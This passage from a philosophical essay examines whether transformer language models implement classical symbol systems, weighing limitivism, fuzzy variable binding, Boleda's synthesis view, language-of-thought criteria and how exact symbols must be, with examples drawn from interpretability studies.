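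A more serious problem is that limitivism, as it stands, is vague, because McCoy and colleagues do not specify the limit. A network might become perfectly symbolic as its training continues without end, as its size or numerical precision grows, as its soft choices become all-or-nothing, or as noise disappears. These are different claims. If noise is the only obstacle, today's networks are already symbol systems, though unreliable ones. If the obstacle is a lack of training, later versions of a model should have more exact symbols than earlier ones.

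The evidence that networks fall short of being classical is also less direct than it looks. The success rate of the edits depends on both GPT-OSS and the accuracy of the researchers' account of its roles. Even in a perfectly classical machine, some memory edits would fail if they were based on a slightly wrong account of its grammar. The other main evidence is that the decoder did better on idealized vectors than on the model's own, but this may be only because the idealized vectors included words that the model's vectors had lost.

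### Fuzzy binding

Raphaël Millière thinks that transformers escape the dilemma, which he calls a false dichotomy in the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University. He accepts that modern networks perform content-independent computations over representations with constituent structure, but denies that this makes them classical. A classical system strings discrete symbols together and binds variables exactly, whereas he says a transformer composes distributed vectors by a fuzzy kind of variable binding, which attention makes possible.

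Attention can blend several values, whereas a classical machine that looks up a variable gets only one. An attention head converts its match scores into proportions using exponentials, so what it retrieves depends on how much the scores differ. Suppose only "banana" and "apple" are available. If the score for "banana" is higher by 10, the head takes 99.995% of its information from "banana". If it is higher by 1, the head takes 73% from "banana" and 27% from "apple".

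In a June 2022 talk, Millière concluded that "Compositionality does not require constituent structure". In the ANU abstract, which is undated but seems to be later, he describes networks as having constituents but combining them in a non-classical way. The change is partly one of terminology, because in 2022 he used "constituency" only for the classical arrangement in which the parts are present along with the whole. He was already describing a "soft" form of variable binding then.

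The claim that transformers don't string symbols together is the weaker part of this view. When a model binds a banana to a box, it keeps a separate vector for each, side by side, which is closer to classical structure than a tensor product is. Aydede would also count how a system joins its symbols as an implementation detail. So the case for a third option depends on the fuzziness, and on whether it affects what the network does.

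Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, also denies that we must choose between symbolic and distributed approaches. She argues that language is partly regular and partly messy. For example, English verbs take a past tense and prepositions don't, but nobody can say for certain whether "frightened" in "the frightened child" is a verb form or an adjective. She thinks language models succeed because they can use near-discrete codes for the regular parts, continuous codes for the messy parts, and anything in between.

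It is plausible that language models are approximately symbolic, but this doesn't tell us whether they have constituents. Boleda, who acknowledges that near-symbolic behaviour is hard to define, counts a network as near-symbolic if it has small parts, such as single units or attention heads, that are causally involved in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. The circuit for "is" and "are" in Pythia-1b passes this test. But the "A&B" node in Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy network would pass a similar test without having any constituents, and a tensor product spread over thousands of units might fail even though its parts are reusable.

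### A language of thought?

Some philosophers prefer to ask whether a system has a language of thought, which needn't be an all-or-nothing matter. In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum propose six properties that tend to occur together in language-like representations:

- discrete constituents
- roles that are independent of their fillers
- predicates that apply to arguments, as "loves" applies to John and Mary
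- logical operators, such as "not" and "or"
- inferential promiscuity, which means that many different inferences can use the same representation
- abstract conceptual content, which doesn't depend on how a thing looks or sounds.

A system could have most of these properties but not all, and language models seem to have some and lack others. The tests with withheld pairs suggest that fillers and roles are independent. Qwen2.5-3B has separate codes for reporting an object's colour and for applying a rule to it, which counts against inferential promiscuity.

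Piccinini requires less of a language of thought. Its parts must be able to serve as subject and predicate and combine into something like simple sentences, which must in turn combine into complex ones. He calls a language of thought classical if its representations and computations are digital, and he argues that what is known about neurons rules this out for brains. He thinks the evidence supports a non-classical version, in which some neural representations mirror some of the structure of natural language but encode information in a non-digital form, and the operations on them depend on many features besides syntax.

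This argument doesn't carry over directly to language models, which run on digital chips. But running on digital chips doesn't by itself make a network's representations digital, just as simulating the weather on a digital computer doesn't make temperature a digital quantity. The answer depends on whether the network's own representations are discrete at the level where its operations use them. If its tags and positions vary by degree in ways that affect those operations, the network would presumably count as non-classical in Piccinini's sense.

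Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) are more sceptical. In *How LLMs Might Think*, they argue that if language models think at all, their thinking is only associative, as when the thought of salt brings pepper to mind. They contrast this with inference. One account of inference they discuss, by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, relies on constituent structure. On this account, a thinker infers when a rule built into its architecture applies to a thought because of the thought's form. "The chair is black" and "the couch is brown" have the same form, so the same rules apply to both.

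Their own test is to ask how one can change the way a thinker gets from one thought to another, which doesn't require looking inside the thinker. They claim that with language models, only methods that change associations work. They expect interpretability results mostly to support this claim, but some seem to count against it. Llama-3.1-70B completed A B A patterns made of random tokens, so it couldn't have relied on past associations between those tokens.

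Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that a part of a system can make inferences when the system as a whole doesn't. People's visual systems work out how far away things are, but nobody thinks people make inferences whenever they see. Similarly, attention heads could follow formal rules in a model that, as a whole, only makes associations. This reply would protect their thesis, but it would also mean the thesis is compatible with classical structure inside the network.

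### How exact do symbols have to be?

Every digital computer is physically analogue. In one common family of chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as a 0 and an input above 2 volts counts as a 1, so an input of 2.7 volts is exactly a 1, not an approximate one. A gate given inputs in these ranges is designed to output less than 0.4 volts or more than 2.4, which leaves a margin for error at the next gate. Small errors therefore disappear at each step instead of adding up.

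A deviation from an ideal symbol is harmless, then, if later steps respond as though it weren't there. Parts of a network can work like this. Boleda's example is the sigmoid, a function that some networks apply to a unit's total input:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When the input to a sigmoid unit rises from 5 to 6, the output barely changes, from 0.993 to 0.998, but when the input rises from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0.50 to 0.73. The same unit can therefore be nearly all-or-nothing or vary gradually, depending on the range of its inputs in the network.

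Some of the codes in language models seem more continuous than discrete. A digital chip doesn't use voltages halfway between those for 0 and 1, but Feng and Steinhardt found that a weighted sum of two binding tags also works as a tag. A model's code for a place in the middle of a long list seems to indicate a region rather than an exact position.

Counting a system's outright errors doesn't show whether it has a rule. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a mind can have a rule built in even if the rule describes only a small percentage of what it does, provided that performance errors account for the rest. It can also behave in accordance with a rule without having it. A computer with faulty memory is still a digital computer. So if one edit in ten fails in GPT-OSS, the cause of the failures matters more than how often they occur. If edits fail because words interfere with one another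 in a crowded vector, the network may still be implementing a symbol system, though not reliably. The case is weaker for the network that translates a phrase correctly with "green" but incorrectly with "yellow", because there the content of a symbol affects whether the operation works.

### Noise or useful work

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the deviations help networks combine systematic processing with statistical knowledge, rather than being just noise. One of Boleda's examples shows how this might work. English speakers accept both "A group of students is crossing the street" and "A group of students are crossing the street". "Group" is singular in form but refers to several people. A rule that classifies every subject as either singular or plural can't allow both verbs. A linguist could give "group" an extra feature meaning "refers to several things", but Boleda doubts that discrete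 features could capture all the relevant aspects of meaning. A network could instead represent "group" as somewhat plural.

GPT-OSS depended little on such deviations in six tasks, since it did almost as well when McCoy and colleagues replaced its vectors with exact tensor products. But the researchers chose these tasks, such as arithmetic and syllogisms, because people traditionally regard them as symbolic, so nobody would expect the deviations to matter most there.

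A tensor product combines its parts exactly, but the parts can still resemble each other. The vectors for "spy" and "agent" can be similar, for example, and later layers can use that similarity. A network could therefore combine its symbols exactly and still represent meaning by degrees. Classicists could accept this as long as the operations that depend on structure ignore the similarity. A network would depart further from classical theory if the binding itself were a matter of degree and the network used those differences in degree.

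Even a network that implemented a symbol system exactly might differ from an ordinary computer in how it breaks down and how it learns, both of which psychologists study. McCoy and colleagues mention that it might get gradually worse when damaged, where a conventional program might stop working. It might also learn more easily, because small changes to its weights make small changes to its behaviour, which lets training improve it step by step. So even if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that such a network implements a classical system, it doesn't follow that psychologists can ignore the network's other properties.
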